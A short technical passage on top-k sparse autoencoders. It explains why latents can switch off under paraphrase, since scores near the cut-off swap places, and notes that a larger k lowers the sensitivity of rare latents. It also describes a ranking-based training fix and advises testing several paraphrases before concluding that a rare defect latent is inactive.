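Latents that are active on a text can be inactive on its paraphrase, mostly because of the cut-off, which leaves only the k highest-scoring latents active. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 4.95, 1.99 and 2.02, the third latent replaces the second, although hardly anything has changed in the model. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 64.5% to 49.7%, because more latents had scores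 close to the cut-off. Huang and colleagues raised sensitivity by about 9 percentage points by training the sparse autoencoder to rank a text's active latents above their closest competitors on the paraphrase.

Some rarely active latents should switch off when a prompt is paraphrased, because they respond to its particular wording. But a latent for an uncommon defect will often be rarely active too. If it doesn't activate on one test prompt, the engineer should try several paraphrases and check its score before the cut-off is applied.
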